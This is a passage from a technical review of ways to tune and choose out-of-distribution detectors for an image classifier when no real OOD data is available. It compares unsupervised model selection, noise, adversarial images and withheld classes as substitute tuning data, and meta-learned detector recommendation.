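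For the lesion classifier, the more basic obstacle is that the method needs unlabelled outliers in the data, and the developers' images contain no unknown conditions. In the method's main experiments, the training set was also the test set. Without outliers, loss entropy measures how unevenly the network has learned the familiar images, so a low value could mean only that a few rare but genuine cases are still difficult.

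Stopping early may also have no benefit when the training data is clean. When Huang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on ordinary examples only, its AUROC rose steadily until training converged. Loss entropy would make more sense if the developers later retrained the detector on unlabelled images from the clinic, because those images would contain some of the unknown conditions, like the unlabelled mix that Franc and colleagues use.

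### Seven strategies and 297 models

The broadest test of measures that need no labels gave largely negative results. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared seven strategies for choosing an outlier detector and its settings. Each strategy chose one of 297 models, built from eight algorithms, for each of 39 datasets.

Three of the strategies evaluate each model on its own. One divides a model's scores into a high group and a low group and checks whether the groups are tight and well separated. Another checks whether most of the scores lie close together. The third, IREOS, also uses the original data and checks whether the points with high scores are easy to separate from the rest.

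The other four strategies favour models that agree with other models. UDR compares each model with the same algorithm under other settings. Model centrality compares it with all the models equally, while HITS gives more weight to those that seem reliable. The ensemble strategy compares it with the combined ranking of a selected group of models.

| Way of choosing | What it rewards | Mean average precision |
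|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 34.2% |
| Cluster quality | Two well-separated groups of scores | 35.4% |
| Excess mass | Tightly packed scores for most points | 32.2% |
| IREOS | High scores for separable points | 33.5% |
| UDR | Agreement across settings | 37.9–38.4% |
| Model centrality | Agreement with all models | 39.5–40.4% |
| HITS | Weighted agreement | 39.7% |
| Ensemble | Agreement with a selected group | 37.1% |
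| Isolation forest, random settings | – | 39.9% |

Ma and colleagues found that none of the strategies that evaluate models individually was significantly better than choosing a model at random. This included cluster quality, even though they supplied the true number of outliers. Cluster quality can be high for a model that doesn't detect outliers, since giving each point a random score of 0 or 1 produces two perfectly separated groups. It can also select models that do worse than chance. When Huang and colleagues used it to choose a training step for NeuTraL, the average AUROC was 30.9%, compared with the 50% expected from random scores.

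The strategies based on agreement were all significantly better than random choice, but none was significantly better than an isolation forest with random settings. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags the points that become separated after few splits. It trains very quickly, so training 297 models only to match it makes little sense. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the seven strategies would be useful in practice.

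The isolation forest did only about as well as the 84th best model on each dataset, and another algorithm did better on 28 of the 39 datasets. The pool usually contained good models, but the strategies failed to select them.

Later researchers have been more optimistic. In *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025) use a strategy of this kind to tune detectors of unusual nodes in networks such as citation graphs, and test it with ten detection algorithms on ten datasets. They warn that many published detectors owe their good results to label leakage, because researchers chose the settings using the labels of the test data. A developer without labels may therefore be unable to match a method's published performance, even with the same code. In Li and colleagues' setting, though, the anomalies are already in the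 graph during training.

Scoring models by how much they agree can reward models that share the same mistakes. To avoid this, *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models* (Idan, 2024) builds an ensemble whose members agree on which points are strong outliers but disagree on the order of fairly ordinary points. Idan treats this pattern as a sign that their errors are independent. On ten datasets, the ensemble did better than the average model, and using it to judge other models worked about as well as using labels.

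Beating the average model is easier than beating an isolation forest, and agreement-based strategies had already beaten the average model in Ma and colleagues' study. Idan's ensemble also needs data with strong outliers that its members can agree on. The lesion developers have no such outliers before deployment unless they make artificial ones.

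## Tuning experiments with substitute data

Developers who have no real OOD images can make substitutes or borrow them from other datasets. They run each candidate detector on in-distribution validation images and the substitutes, calculate its AUROC, and choose the settings with the highest value. Unlike validation accuracy or density-model likelihood, this proxy can compare detectors of any kind and any settings. But it only helps if the settings that work best on the substitutes also work well on the real OOD inputs the detector will receive.

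### Borrowing another dataset

Two older experiments show how much the choice of substitute can matter. One concerns ODIN, which has two settings. The temperature T is the constant that divides the logits, and the step size ε controls a small change to the image before scoring:

x̂ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x)),

where S(x) is the top softmax probability at temperature T. The change moves every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident. This helps detection if it raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images.

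Tajwar and colleagues tried 44 combinations of temperature and step size for each pair of datasets. These are their results for a network trained on CIFAR-100, where the untuned version uses T = 1,000 and ε = 0:

| OOD data | Best ε | AUROC, untuned | AUROC, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| STL-10 (similar objects) | 0 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.005 | 83.1% | 90.1% |
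| LSUN (scenes) | 0.005 | 84.7% | 91.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 81.2% | 96.2% |

A developer who used house numbers as the substitute would choose a step size of ε = 0.01, although the best value for CIFAR-10 images is zero. The best ε also depends on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, the best ε for house numbers was 0.1. When Tajwar and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1,000, the best ε for the full training set did very badly with the small one, and vice versa. They found no principled way to set ε without OOD data, and they set it to zero because a badly chosen positive value could make ODIN worse than maximum softmax probability.

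The other experiment tested directly how well settings transfer between OOD datasets. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, tuned ODIN and a Mahalanobis detector on one OOD dataset and tested them on others. The tuning datasets included photographs, digits, clothing and noise. The table shows AUROCs for detecting house numbers:

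| Network and ID data | Detector | Tuned on house numbers | Tuned on other datasets (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 91.6% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 96.5% | 68.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 98.6% |

The last column treats the datasets listed in the paper's detailed results as test data. The caption labels them as tuning data, but maximum softmax probability has no settings to tune, and its figures match its results on each listed dataset.

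The Mahalanobis detector's 68.9% average on DenseNet had a standard deviation of 30 points. A spread that wide means some results were below 50%, so a poor substitute can make a good detector worse than chance. Maximum softmax probability scored 77.4% on the same task without tuning. On WideResNet with CIFAR-10, by contrast, the Mahalanobis detector lost less than a point.

No substitute was best for detecting every out-of-distribution dataset. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, noise and scene photographs were among the best tuning data for detecting TinyImageNet images. Handwritten digits and images of letters were best for detecting pictures of clothing.

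Techapanurak and colleagues therefore propose a detector with no settings to tune. They train the network to classify by the cosine of the angle between an image's features and a weight vector for each class, with the largest cosine as the score. It detected house numbers with an AUROC of 96.9% in the DenseNet test on CIFAR-100. However, its design still involved choices that affect detection. For example, they left weight decay, a penalty on large weights, out of the last layer because the detector worked better without it. Applying it there lowered the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 97.7% to 95.2% for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A developer who adopts the method avoids tuning but still depends on whether its designers' OOD data was suitable.

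### Why noise is often too easy

Random noise is the easiest substitute to generate, but its main weakness is that it can fail to separate good detectors from better ones. It would not have shown which of three networks to choose in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018). DeVries and Taylor trained networks with a second output that estimates how confident the network should be, and used this output as the detector score. With house numbers as ID data, all three architectures had an AUROC of 99.9% on both uniform and Gaussian noise, but on cropped scene photographs their AUROC ranged from 95.5% to 97.6%.

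AUROC reaches 100% once every substitute scores below every ID image, so it can't show whether the scores move farther apart after that. Small differences near 100% can also depend on very few images. With 1,000 ID images and 1,000 noise images, there are a million pairs, so the difference between 99.98% and 99.99% is 100 pairs, which could all come from one ID image that scores below 100 noise images.

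When noise is harder to detect, choosing a method by its performance on noise can select the worse one. For a VGG13 network trained on CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor report an AUROC on Gaussian noise of 96.0% for maximum softmax probability and 90.1% for learned confidence. On a combination of five real image datasets, maximum softmax probability scored 93.9% and learned confidence 97.1%. Choosing by noise would have selected maximum softmax probability, with a selection regret of 3.2 points.

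Some researchers still tune on noise. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) introduces a detector that scores an input by how much it would add to the diversity of the training features. Pasarkar and Dieng used Gaussian noise images to choose among 32 combinations of the detector's three settings. It had the highest average AUROC of the 12 detectors they compared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so a detector tuned on noise can still perform well. But they acknowledge that noise may not represent the inputs a detector will receive in deployment. They also tuned eight of the 11 rival detectors on noise, so their comparison partly measures how well each detector performs when tuned this way.

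### Misclassified validation images

The validation images that the classifier gets wrong are difficult images that every developer already has. DeVries and Taylor use them to choose the detector threshold that best separates correct from incorrect predictions, then apply that threshold to OOD images.

Detection error is the average of the share of ID images flagged and the share of OOD images accepted. For three networks trained on CIFAR-10, tuning the threshold on substitute data instead of real OOD images raised the detection error of maximum softmax probability by at most 0.6 points and that of learned confidence by 0.9 to 1.8 points. The substitute data always gave a higher threshold than the best one for the real OOD images, so the detector flagged too many ID images but missed fewer OOD ones. For the lesion classifier, flagging too many ID images is probably better than missing more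 OOD ones.

Misclassified images are less suitable for choosing the detector itself, because a detector's score on them measures how well it finds mistakes rather than new classes. Choosing by that score would rule out GRAM. There may also be too few misclassified images. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes only 50 mistakes on 1,000 validation images, so the standard error of the share that a detector flags can be as large as 7 percentage points.

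### Withholding classes from the training data

A more realistic substitute is a class that the network could have learned but did not. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, turn this idea into a general tuning procedure:

1. Choose M of the known classes at random and remove their images from the training data.
2. Train a new network with the same architecture on the remaining classes.
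3. Draw several balanced samples of images from the remaining and the withheld classes.
4. Repeat these steps with N different random choices of classes.
5. Search for the detector settings with the highest AUROC, averaged over all the networks and samples.
6. Do all of this for several values of M, draw fresh samples, and keep the settings from the M with the best score.
7. Use these settings with the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

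The search in step 5 uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings to try based on the results so far. Averaging over many networks matters because a single withheld class may be unusually easy or hard to detect.

The lesion developers could withhold each of their eight diagnoses in turn, which would require training eight networks. Withholding every pair would require 28 more. The procedure assumes that good settings for a network trained on seven diagnoses are also good for one trained on eight. This assumption is more plausible when M is small compared with the number of classes.

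In the published algorithm, the familiar images in step 3 come from the new network's training data. Validation images would be safer. A network may score a training image as familiar because it has memorised that image, which will not happen with new photographs of the same diagnosis. The problem is most obvious for a nearest-neighbour detector, because any stored training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

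### Five detectors and three substitutes

Mondal and colleagues compared withheld classes with Gaussian noise and adversarial images as substitutes for OOD data. They made each adversarial image by changing every pixel of an ID image by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. They chose the noise level and the size of the pixel change by the same rule as M in step 6. If that rule picks the setting with the highest AUROC, it favours the substitutes that are easiest to detect, which are the least informative.

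They tuned five post-hoc detectors. Three of them have one setting each:

- ReAct has a maximum value at which it clips activations.
- ASH has a percentage of small activations to remove.
- KNN has a number of neighbours, K, between 1 and 500.

VRA has three settings, α, β and γ. It changes activations below α to zero, adds γ to those between α and β, and replaces those above β with β. For example, with α = 0.5, β = 2 and γ = 0.3, activations of 0.2, 1 and 3 become 0, 1.3 and 2. PLF has seven settings, which define a more general curve made of three straight lines.

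The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (the usual 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200 (a subset with 200 classes). The OOD test data came from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, with six datasets for each CIFAR network and five for each ImageNet network. Each cell in the table gives the average AUROC over these datasets after tuning on noise, adversarial images and withheld classes, in that order:

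| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 89.3 / 89.0 / 89.8% | 76.8 / 79.2 / 80.7% | 88.0 / 87.5 / 87.5% | 87.2 / 85.0 / 86.6% |
| ASH | 77.9 / 81.0 / 79.8% | 79.1 / 79.2 / 79.0% | 87.2 / 89.4 / 88.4% | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.4% |
| KNN | 92.0 / 92.0 / 92.0% | 81.5 / 81.5 / 81.6% | 87.7 / 88.3 / 87.5% | 71.4 / 82.6 / 82.6% |
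| VRA | 74.5 / 89.0 / 89.8% | 68.7 / 79.1 / 80.8% | 86.1 / 87.7 / 88.5% | 82.3 / 83.2 / 85.2% |
| PLF | 86.0 / 87.6 / 89.3% | 67.6 / 80.1 / 80.9% | 81.5 / 80.3 / 87.1% | 84.5 / 84.2 / 86.4% |

Tuning with withheld classes clearly helps VRA and PLF, the two detectors with several settings. It gave them the highest AUROC of the three substitutes in 39 of 54 comparisons. For the detectors with one setting, it did so in 32 of 81, not much more than the 27 expected if all three substitutes were equally good. Both counts include a fifth network, a MobileNet-V2 trained on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, PLF's reported AUROC was highest with withheld classes on three of the five OOD datasets, not on all five as stated in the paper's text.

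Tuning on noise produced the largest differences. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, VRA's AUROC was 71.8% after tuning on noise, 85.7% after tuning on adversarial images, and 86.2% after tuning on withheld classes. The noise result had a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, compared with less than 1 point for the other two. This is probably because many combinations of VRA's three settings detect noise almost perfectly, so the search ends at an arbitrary one. ReAct has fewer settings to tune, and its AUROC on the same data was 85.8% after tuning on noise and 86.4% after tuning on withheld classes.

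### A tie between noise and adversarial images

Mondal and colleagues tuned KNN once on noise and once on adversarial images. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, both versions had an AUROC of 89.55% on CIFAR-100 images. Their results on the other five OOD datasets also agreed to two decimal places, so the search probably chose the same or nearly the same K both times.

This could happen if both tuning scores were close to 100% for most values of K, which would give no basis for choosing among them. It could also happen if K has little effect on this dataset. Mondal and colleagues report neither the tuning scores nor the chosen values of K, so neither explanation can be checked directly.

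Other results suggest that K has little effect on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC on the two near-OOD datasets was 90.4% after tuning on noise, 90.5% with withheld classes and 90.6% with real OOD images. If these methods chose clearly different values of K, the choice hardly mattered. Saturated tuning scores may have contributed to the exact tie, but they would have barely reduced detection performance.

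K matters much more on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50. KNN's AUROC for detecting iNaturalist images of plants and animals was 63.8% when K was tuned on noise and 86.4% when it was tuned on adversarial images. So even if the choice of K makes little difference on one dataset, it may still need tuning on another.

A developer can investigate such a tie by plotting the tuning AUROC against K. If the curve stays near 100%, it provides almost no information about which K is best, whereas a curve that stays near 85% suggests that K makes little difference, at least for inputs that resemble the substitutes.

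### Withheld classes are mostly like near-OOD data

Photographs of a withheld diagnosis show a different condition from the other seven, but they come from the same clinics and cameras. This is a semantic shift with almost no covariate shift, so the photographs resemble those of a ninth skin condition much more than a photograph of a shoe. Settings that work well on withheld classes should therefore transfer better to near-OOD than to far-OOD data.

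The ImageNet results fit this expectation. Mondal and colleagues compared their detectors with versions tuned on real OOD images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. These are the average AUROCs on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50:

| Tuning data | PLF, near-OOD | PLF, far-OOD | VRA, near-OOD | VRA, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 71.2% | 93.4% | 67.8% | 92.0% |
| Adversarial images | 75.0% | 90.3% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
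| Withheld classes | 78.1% | 91.9% | 75.3% | 91.9% |
| Real OOD images | 76.8% | 95.3% | 77.8% | 94.9% |

Noise has the opposite bias. For PLF, it was better than withheld classes on far-OOD data but 7 points worse on near-OOD data. Its advantage came mainly from pictures of textures, which perhaps look more like noise than photographs of objects do.

Across all five detectors on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K (with ResNet-50), tuning on withheld classes beat tuning on real OOD images in eight of ten near-OOD comparisons, though mostly by small margins. It did worse in all ten far-OOD comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. The real OOD images had an advantage in the far-OOD comparisons because they came from OpenImage-O, and other images from that dataset make up one of the three far-OOD test sets.

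On CIFAR-10, real OOD data helped PLF even on near-OOD images:

| Detector | Number of settings | Near-OOD AUROC, withheld classes | Near-OOD AUROC, real OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| VRA | 3 | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| PLF | 7 | 86.8% | 89.7% |

The additional settings of VRA and PLF improved detection only when they were tuned on real OOD images. When all three detectors were tuned on withheld classes, the simplest did slightly better than the other two. The real OOD images again came from the same source as one of the test sets, TinyImageNet, so the 3-point gap for PLF may overstate the benefit of real data. Still, Mondal and colleagues' conclusion that their method causes no appreciable loss of performance seems too strong for PLF. KNN did better than all three on this task, at about 90.5% with either kind of tuning.

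Withheld classes can also make a harmful training recipe look harmless, as happened with MixUp in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### The cost of retraining

Withholding classes requires training new networks, whereas noise and adversarial images can be used with the network a developer already has. Mondal and colleagues' design used 50 networks for CIFAR-10 (five values of M with ten random choices each), 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200 and 30 for each architecture on ImageNet-1K. A developer can reuse these networks for every post-hoc detector but would have to train a new set for each new training recipe.

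Mondal and colleagues say each experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation. If this is the time needed to train and test one small network, 50 networks would take about 25 hours. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet normally takes far longer on such a machine. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that the method could be expensive for large language models and for tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image.

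Most of the computation comes from trying several values of M, the number of withheld classes, and this may not be worthwhile. On ImageNet-200, the published results for ASH, KNN and PLF use M = 10, which gave the lowest or joint-lowest average AUROC for all three detectors. The best alternative was about 0.9 points better for each. The selection rule may have failed because it compares AUROCs from different problems. A value of M can score highly because its withheld classes were easy to detect, even if its settings transfer poorly. Fixing M in advance would reduce the number of CIFAR-10 networks from 50 to 10. However, the choice of M can matter more for flexible detectors. PLF's average AUROC on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50 ranged from 85.1% to 87.3% depending on M.

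### Choosing a detector from past results

A developer can also choose a detector by looking at how the candidates performed on earlier problems, instead of testing them on substitutes. *MetaOOD* automates this for 11 detectors. The system records each detector's AUROC on a collection of benchmark datasets. A language model converts short descriptions of the datasets and detectors into lists of numbers, and a set of decision trees learns to predict AUROC from these numbers. For a new problem, the system recommends the detector with the highest predicted AUROC, without running any of the detectors.

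In a test on 24 new pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the paper ranked *MetaOOD* and 11 other ways of choosing by the AUROC of the detector each one selected:

| Way of choosing | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| *MetaOOD* | 3.2 |
| Always the detector with the best average on past datasets | 4.5 |
| Asking the language model GPT-4o mini | 4.5 |
| Random choice | 7.9 |
| Always maximum softmax probability | 9.0 |
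| Always ODIN | 10.8 |

*MetaOOD* was significantly better than every alternative. However, its input includes a description of the OOD data, which the lesion developers lack. They could describe several kinds of image that might turn up in the clinic and check whether the recommendation changes. If it does, their uncertainty about the OOD data carries over to the recommendation.

Always using the detector with the best past average needs no such description and achieves almost three-quarters of *MetaOOD*'s improvement in rank over random choice. GPT-4o mini had the same average rank because it always recommended the same detector, OpenMax. Average rank does not measure selection regret, though, because detectors with neighbouring ranks can score a fraction of a point or ten points apart.

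Both approaches also depend on the new problem resembling the old ones. The benchmarks contain everyday objects, scenes, digits, clothing and textures, but no medical images. The paper describes its test datasets as new to the system, but one collection of textures is in both the training and test datasets. *MetaOOD* still gives an answer when no past problem is similar enough, and its developers list the ability to abstain as future work. Measures of feature geometry can also predict suitable detectors, but they have the same difficulty with unfamiliar networks.

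### Choosing a detector for each input

A developer can select different groups of detectors for different inputs, as Xue and colleagues do in work presented at the CVPR conference in 2024. *MetaOOD* treats selection for each input as a separate problem from choosing one detector for a whole task. Selecting by input is attractive when the kind of OOD data is unknown, because photographs of a shoe and of a ninth skin condition may need different detectors.

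The simplest way to combine detectors is to flag an input if any of them flags it, but this increases false alarms. If five detectors each accept 95% of ID images and their errors are unrelated, all five accept only 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To accept 95% overall, each detector would have to accept about 99%. Developers can set the detectors' thresholds on validation images alone, without assuming that the errors are unrelated. But looser thresholds also make each detector miss more OOD images, so the combination is better than a single detector only if its members catch sufficiently different ones, which developers can't check with validation images.
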